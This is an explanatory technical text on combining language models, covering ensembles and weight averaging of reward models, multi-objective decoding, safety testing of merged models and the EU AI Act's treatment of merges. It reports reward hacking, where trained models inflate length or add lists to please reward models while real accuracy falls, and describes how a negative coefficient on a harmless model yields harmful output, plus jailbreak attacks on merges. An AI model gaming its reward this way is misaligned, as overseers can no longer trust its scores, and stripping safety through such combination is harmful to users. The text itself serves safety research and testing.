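### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

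Suppose a safe model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests and a capable model gives them to 90%. The table uses invented numbers to compare ways of combining the two.

| Method | Unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 10 |
| Capable model alone | 900 |
| Average the probabilities of whole answers | 455 |
| Multiply the probabilities and rescale | 232 |
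| Capable model writes, a checker can veto | 45 |

Averaging the two models' answer probabilities gives an unsafe-answer rate equal to the mean of their individual rates. The convexity guarantee holds here but isn't much use. Multiplying the probabilities does better because an answer then needs a reasonable probability from both models. The figure of 232 is based on the assumption that the models differ only in how often they answer unsafely, not in how they word their answers.

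With a veto, one objection is enough to block an answer. The last row assumes that the checker, which could be the safe model acting as a judge, catches 95% of unsafe answers. If it also blocks 5% of harmless answers, users lose 50 of every 1,000. Adding a second checker with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the number of unsafe answers that get through from 45 to about two, but nearly double the number of harmless answers lost. If the second checker made the same mistakes as the first, neither number would change.

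### Ensembles of reward models

Developers face the same choice between averaging outputs and averaging weights when they build reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. This often leads to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

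In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. At any one size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two of them with different pre-training seeds picked different answers more than half the time when choosing the best of 16.

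The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of several summaries. At the largest model size, the summary picked by a single reward model beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pre-training, and to 90% with one whose members did not. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the results, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the others.

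Ensembles of reward models did not stop reward hacking when every member rewarded the same trick. Training a chat assistant against an ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

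Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the lowest score in the ensemble, so that one low score was enough to mark an output down. This was slightly better than the mean for some of the smaller models but worse than the alternatives overall. It can't help against a trick to which every member gives a high score.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on average, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. However, averaging can bring the scores closer to the true reward only by removing errors that differ between ensemble members.

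*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a more varied ensemble. A language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average score from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so using evaluators with different developers and pre-training was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

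Monitoring disagreement between the judges would not necessarily reveal this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement provides information about individual judges' errors but not about an error they all share. It also cites a finding that correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all of them fail at once. For example, if three judges each fail half the time and no two judges' failures are correlated, all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never.

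### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of reward models instead of their scores. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pre-trained model with slightly different settings, then averaged them into a single reward model, known as a model soup.

On summaries unlike those in the training data, the averaged model was about as accurate as an ensemble or slightly better. The difference was clearer when the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels in the training data. The averaged model learned fewer of the reversed labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

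Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$. An ensemble of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging the networks' parameters instead makes that weight proportional to $p^2$, because averaging scales the feature by $p$ in each layer. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn and an accidental one that 20% learn would have weights of 0.9 and 0.2 in the ensemble, but 0.81 and 0.04 in the averaged model. With $L$ layers, the weight in the averaged model would be proportional to $p^L$.

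Dilution is useful here because it weakens whatever only a few of the models have learned. When the models are specialists, however, it also weakens the skills that developers want to keep. If one of two models has a skill, averaging their outputs keeps half of the skill's effect, while averaging the weights of two-layer networks keeps a quarter. Extending the argument to specialists is an inference that depends on the same simplified network.

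Ramé and colleagues then trained language models using the averaged reward model. A language model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the same large model that had produced the preference labels, so this test could not detect errors in the labels. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the best performance.

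The averaged reward model worked better than the ensemble even when each had two members. The WARM paper doesn't include training against larger ensembles because of the cost, so it doesn't show how WARM compares with the five-member ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

WARM needs reward models with the same pre-training, because otherwise their weights would not average well. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that the best ensembles have members with different pre-training. The shared pre-training that makes weight averaging possible also makes the members more likely to share errors. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model favours long summaries, their average probably will too. They also point out that disagreement among an ensemble's members can serve as a warning, which a single averaged model can't provide.

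Ensembles that need less compute may have the same weakness. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their output layers or LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better, but in both kinds the members still share their pre-training.

### When combining outputs is optimal

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proved that combining outputs can be optimal where no average of the weights is. They consider models that start from the same reference model and train for different rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. During training, each model also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model's probabilities. For the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best possible model for reward $R_i$ is

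$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising each model's probabilities to the power $w_i$ and multiplying them adds up the rewards in the exponent. If the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, the result is exactly the best model for the combined reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

For example, suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The first answer scores 1 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the second scores the reverse, and the third, a compromise, scores ½ on both. The helpful and harmless models each give the compromise a probability of 35%. Averaging their probabilities leaves it at 35%, but taking the geometric mean and renormalizing raises it to 45%, which is optimal for an equal mix of the rewards.

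The penalty is essential because without it, each model would always give its own top-ranked answer, and the outputs would contain no information about the compromise.

Shi and colleagues built a small two-layer network with three possible answers to show that averaging weights can miss the optimum. Each of three models learns to prefer a different answer. Averaging them with coefficients $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ gives the answers scores of $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$, because each model's coefficient scales its contribution in both layers. If the rewards have weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal scores must rise in steps of 1/3. The smallest coefficients that achieve this are 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which sum to 1.39, but the coefficients of an average must sum to 1.

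In this counterexample, averaging falls short because it dilutes the models' changes, not because the models conflict. If the reference model's weights are all zero, which makes the three answers equally likely, adding the task vectors with coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 gives exactly the optimal model. The shortfall is also small, since using the reward weights as averaging coefficients gives a combined reward of 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the optimum. The proof therefore shows that weight averaging has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that averaging usually performs badly.

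The guarantee for combining outputs assumes that every model is optimal for its reward, although Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss when the models are only close to optimal. The guarantee applies to whole answers, but their practical method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), picks one token at a time and so only approximates the optimum.

One experiment combined versions of Llama 2 trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using ten different weightings of the three objectives. With equal weightings, MOD scored 0.44 and weight averaging scored 0.39. MOD did better with seven of the weightings, and weight averaging did better with the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

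MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion weights and two models with 13 billion, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. The table lists the models' shares of each mixture in that order.

| Model | Coding | School mathematics | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7% | 33.0% | 5.0% |
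| Safety model | 26.2% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| General model | 27.4% | 49.5% | 1.1% |
| Equal mixture | 22.0% | 48.5% | 0.01% |
| 75%, 10% and 15% | 45.1% | 44.0% | 0.58% |

The last mixture was better at coding than any of its members and much less toxic than the coding model. But the equal mixture was worse at coding than all three. The convexity guarantee does not rule this out, because each program is judged as a whole, as either working or not.

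Combining outputs can also remove safety. MOD still works when one model's coefficient is negative, which pushes the answers away from what that model was trained to produce. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for harmlessness a negative coefficient and one trained for helpfulness a coefficient above 1. The combination became steadily more harmful as they made both coefficients larger in magnitude, whereas averaging the models' weights with the same coefficients soon produced gibberish. Someone with access to both models' probabilities could therefore use the safe model to produce harmful answers without training an unsafe one.

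## What tests of the parts reveal about a merged model

If two fine-tunes of one base model both refuse nearly all harmful requests, it is tempting to conclude that a merge of the two would refuse them as well. The four-way comparison from genetics shows what this conclusion assumes. Let $f$ be the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Adding the task vectors A and B to the base gives

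$$f(AB) = f(0) + [f(A)-f(0)] + [f(B)-f(0)] + e$$

where $f(0)$ is the base model's score and $e$ is the epistasis. Tests of the base and the two fine-tunes supply every term except $e$.

In an invented example, the base model has a refusal rate of 97% and the two fine-tunes have rates of 96% and 95%. Their separate effects predict a rate of 94% for the merged model. To meet an overseer's standard of 90%, $e$, the actual rate minus the predicted one, must be at least −4. The three test results can't establish this, because they are compatible with any refusal rate for the merged model from 0 to 100%, and so with any $e$ from −94 to +6. The overseer needs other evidence to put a limit on $e$.

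Averaging two fine-tunes applies each task vector at half strength. Developers normally test their models only at full strength, so they don't know what either vector does at half strength, even on its own.

The limit must also hold for the inputs that matter. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, ten of them about biological weapons, and the merged model stops refusing those ten. The average refusal rate falls by only one percentage point, which looks harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that interaction can vary widely between types of input. When they merged adapters for safety and translation, the error of the additive prediction was 3.8% of the total change on mathematics prompts and 38.7% on summarisation prompts. Someone who had tested this merge only on mathematics would have seen little interaction. These figures describe the probabilities of the first word of an answer and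 don't show that the answers were harmful. Summaries of the weights and of the training data also failed to predict which new pairs of adapters would interact.

Theory offers a limit for averages, but a loose one. In the bound that Song and Zheng give, the averaged model's loss exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most

$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. Chen and colleagues found directions in which a very short move destroyed every ability they tested, so $L$ is probably enormous for a language model. The bound also covers only the average loss, so it allows severe failures on rare inputs.

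Tests of the parts are still worth running, because a parent model failing a test is more informative than it passing. When Ma and colleagues merged a Qwen model with a fine-tune whose refusals had been deliberately removed, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to as much as 61%.

### How many combinations there are

An overseer could try to measure the interactions in advance. Ten adapters for one base model make 45 pairs. The number of possible combinations of two or more is

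$$2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$$

This counts each adapter as either present or absent. If each adapter that is present could have any of five strengths, there would be about 60 million combinations.

If adapters interacted only in pairs, 56 tests would be enough to predict all the combinations at full strength: one of the base model, ten of single adapters and 45 of pairs. But three adapters together may have further effects that the pair tests miss, and small errors in those tests add up. Suppose every pair has an interaction of −1 point. Merging all ten adapters combines all 45 pairs, so the merged model's refusal rate on harmful requests is 45 points lower than the separate effects predict.

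The pair tests would probably miss this. With the 400 requests that Ma and colleagues used, a refusal rate of 95% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The interaction combines four such scores, so its standard error is about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. Reducing that to half a point would take about 7,600 requests per model.

Testing every combination in advance is therefore impractical, but testing the one that somebody actually wants to use takes only one round of tests.

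### A testing procedure

The main step is to test the final merged weights and to repeat the tests after any further training. This follows from the lack of a limit on $e$, and experiments support it. For example, merged models made by Choudhary and colleagues kept their refusals but could no longer classify medical prompts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, on the grounds that safety properties do not automatically transfer to derivatives. Its checklist for developers includes a comparison with the base model and a specific test for lost safety.

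If the developer used a safety test to choose the mixing coefficients, the final test needs new prompts. Suppose 100 candidate merges all have a true refusal rate of 95%, and each is tested on a separate set of 400 requests. The best will score about 97.5% by luck. This argument is based on statistics rather than experiments with merged models.

Testers should also send requests both with and without the developers' training template, because Zhu and colleagues found that this template can hide an interaction. They recommend plain prompts like those users will send. The evidence is indirect, since they measured word probabilities and not harmful answers, but running the same requests in two formats takes little extra work.

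Results from Ma and colleagues directly support testing a merge's robustness to jailbreaks as well as its responses to fixed prompts. They used six public jailbreak templates to attack merges that had looked similarly safe on fixed prompts. The attacks succeeded 66% to 76% of the time against Qwen merges and 22% to 24% of the time against Llama merges. Testers also need to check the merged model's skills, because a model that has lost them may refuse everything and look safe.

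To find out why a merge did badly, Zhu and colleagues recommend scaling all the task vectors to the same length and comparing the merge with a control that shares one of its parents. For example, a merge of code and safety adapters could be compared with a merge of the same code adapter and a mathematics adapter. If both lose the same amount of safety, the particular pairing is unlikely to be the cause. Testing each part alone at the strength it has in the merge would then separate the side effects of each part from the effects of combining them. Zhu and colleagues showed that such controls reveal differences in a model's outputs, but not that they predict harm. An overseer can reject an unsafe merge without knowing the cause, so finding it matters mainly to developers who want to repair the merge.

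Developers should record the exact version of each parent model, the merging method, the coefficients and the order of any repeated merges. If someone later discovers a weakness in one parent, overseers can use these records to find the merged models that may have inherited it. This is a practical inference, and no experiment here tests whether such records make merged models safer.

### Loss barriers as a warning sign

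A high loss barrier on safety data is a good reason to look more closely at a merge. Measuring the barrier requires building and running models along the line between the parents, so it does not replace testing the merged model. But it takes less work than a full safety test because it needs only the loss on existing text, and nobody has to judge new answers.

A high barrier can be a false alarm. It measures the worst point on the line between the two models, and the developer may have chosen a much better one. If the networks were trained separately, the barrier may also be high only because their neurons are in a different order.

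A low loss barrier doesn't show that a merged model is safe, partly because the barrier is relative to the model's parents. Song and Zheng measure it from the higher of the parents' two losses, so a merged model can be as unsafe as its worse parent and still have no barrier.

Averaging over many inputs can also hide a serious failure. If merging raises the loss by 5 on one request in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.005.

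The barrier also describes only models on the line between the parents, and adding two task vectors at full strength usually produces a model off that line. In the earlier example, there is no barrier between the medical and code fine-tunes, yet the model made by adding both task vectors refuses only 5% of harmful requests.

### Merging after release

The strongest objection to all this is that laboratories test their final models anyway. A company that merges several specialist models can run its usual safety tests on the merged model before releasing it, so it doesn't need to infer anything from the parts.

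Testing the merged model itself works well for merges inside a laboratory, but people also combine models after release. The original developer can't test combinations that don't exist yet, and whoever makes one may lack both the skill and the money for thorough safety tests. A user can even run two adapters together without saving or publishing the merged weights.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* lists 146 recorded derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, spanning five generations. None of the recorded links between these models was a merge, but any of the derivatives could become the parent of one. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. This share is small, but the original developer's safety tests are least likely to apply to these models.

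Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the merged models on public hubs. Ma and colleagues put the number at tens of thousands but give no source. Merged models are hard to count because fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent model, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

It also seems that nobody has counted how many merged models come with safety results, but studies of other groups of models suggest that few do. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and used software to turn the documentation of the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads into standard records. Entries on responsible use and limitations were sparse or missing. The software may have overlooked some information, but even the entries that do exist may be general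 warnings instead of test results.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined derivatives of four small language models. It used a keyword search to filter out many of the model descriptions, then used a language model to classify whether each remaining description documented any safety-related intent or measures.

| Base model | Fine-tunes and adapters | Documented safety intent or measures | Share |
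|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Total | 2,688 | 147 | 5.5% |

The share with actual safety results is probably lower, since stating an intention was enough to count. The keyword search and the automatic judge could also have made mistakes. These are fine-tunes and adapters, so the share for merges could differ, but anyone who merges them will usually start with parents with no documented safety tests.

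Even the number of models with any description is uncertain. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found descriptions for 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reported that more than half had none. Differences in timing or method may explain the gap. Derivative models also tend to have shorter descriptions than their parents, with more text from templates or automatic tools, so a description is weak evidence that anybody tested the model.

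### Merging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these duties, and they mention merging. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

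When a provider merges its own models, the Commission generally treats the result as a later stage of the same model. It counts everything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of one life cycle. The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout. If the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk.

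A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

An ordinary merge falls far below this threshold. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the Commission's formula gives about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Averaging two such models takes one addition and one halving per weight, or about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations, which is 15 trillion times less than the threshold.

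The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that modifications usually involve further training, and that a large amount of training can be expected to change a model significantly. Merging is an exception, because it can greatly change a model's behaviour with almost no computation.

An annex to the guidelines partly addresses this problem. When a developer creates a model by merging, the computation used to train the parents counts towards the merged model's total. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its total exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, so a developer can't avoid that presumption by training the parts separately.

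The guidelines do not settle how to count training that the parents share. Suppose a base model took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and each of two fine-tunes took another $10^{23}$. Counting the base once gives a total of $6.2 \times 10^{24}$, below the limit, while counting it for each parent gives $1.22 \times 10^{25}$, above the limit. Counting it once seems the natural reading, because its developer trained it only once.

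They also leave open whether the parents' training counts towards the one-third test for outside modifiers. A merge of two similar models would always exceed the threshold if all of the second parent's training counted, but very few merges would if only the fine-tuning since their common base counted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, which suggests a narrow reading. Someone who averages two downloaded models is therefore probably not a provider. But the one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that a particular merge had significantly changed a model's risk.

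The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure compliance for changes below the threshold. Orrick takes this to suggest that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the change. That reading is harder to apply to a merged model, because its parents may come from two companies that don't know it exists.

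A provider would not necessarily have to test a merge for safety. The duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk applies only to models classified as having that risk. For other models, the duties mainly concern documentation and copyright, and someone who modifies a model has to cover only the modification. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties. A company that builds a merged model into a product must also follow the Act's rules for that kind of AI system, so the product may face checks that the same model on a public hub does not.
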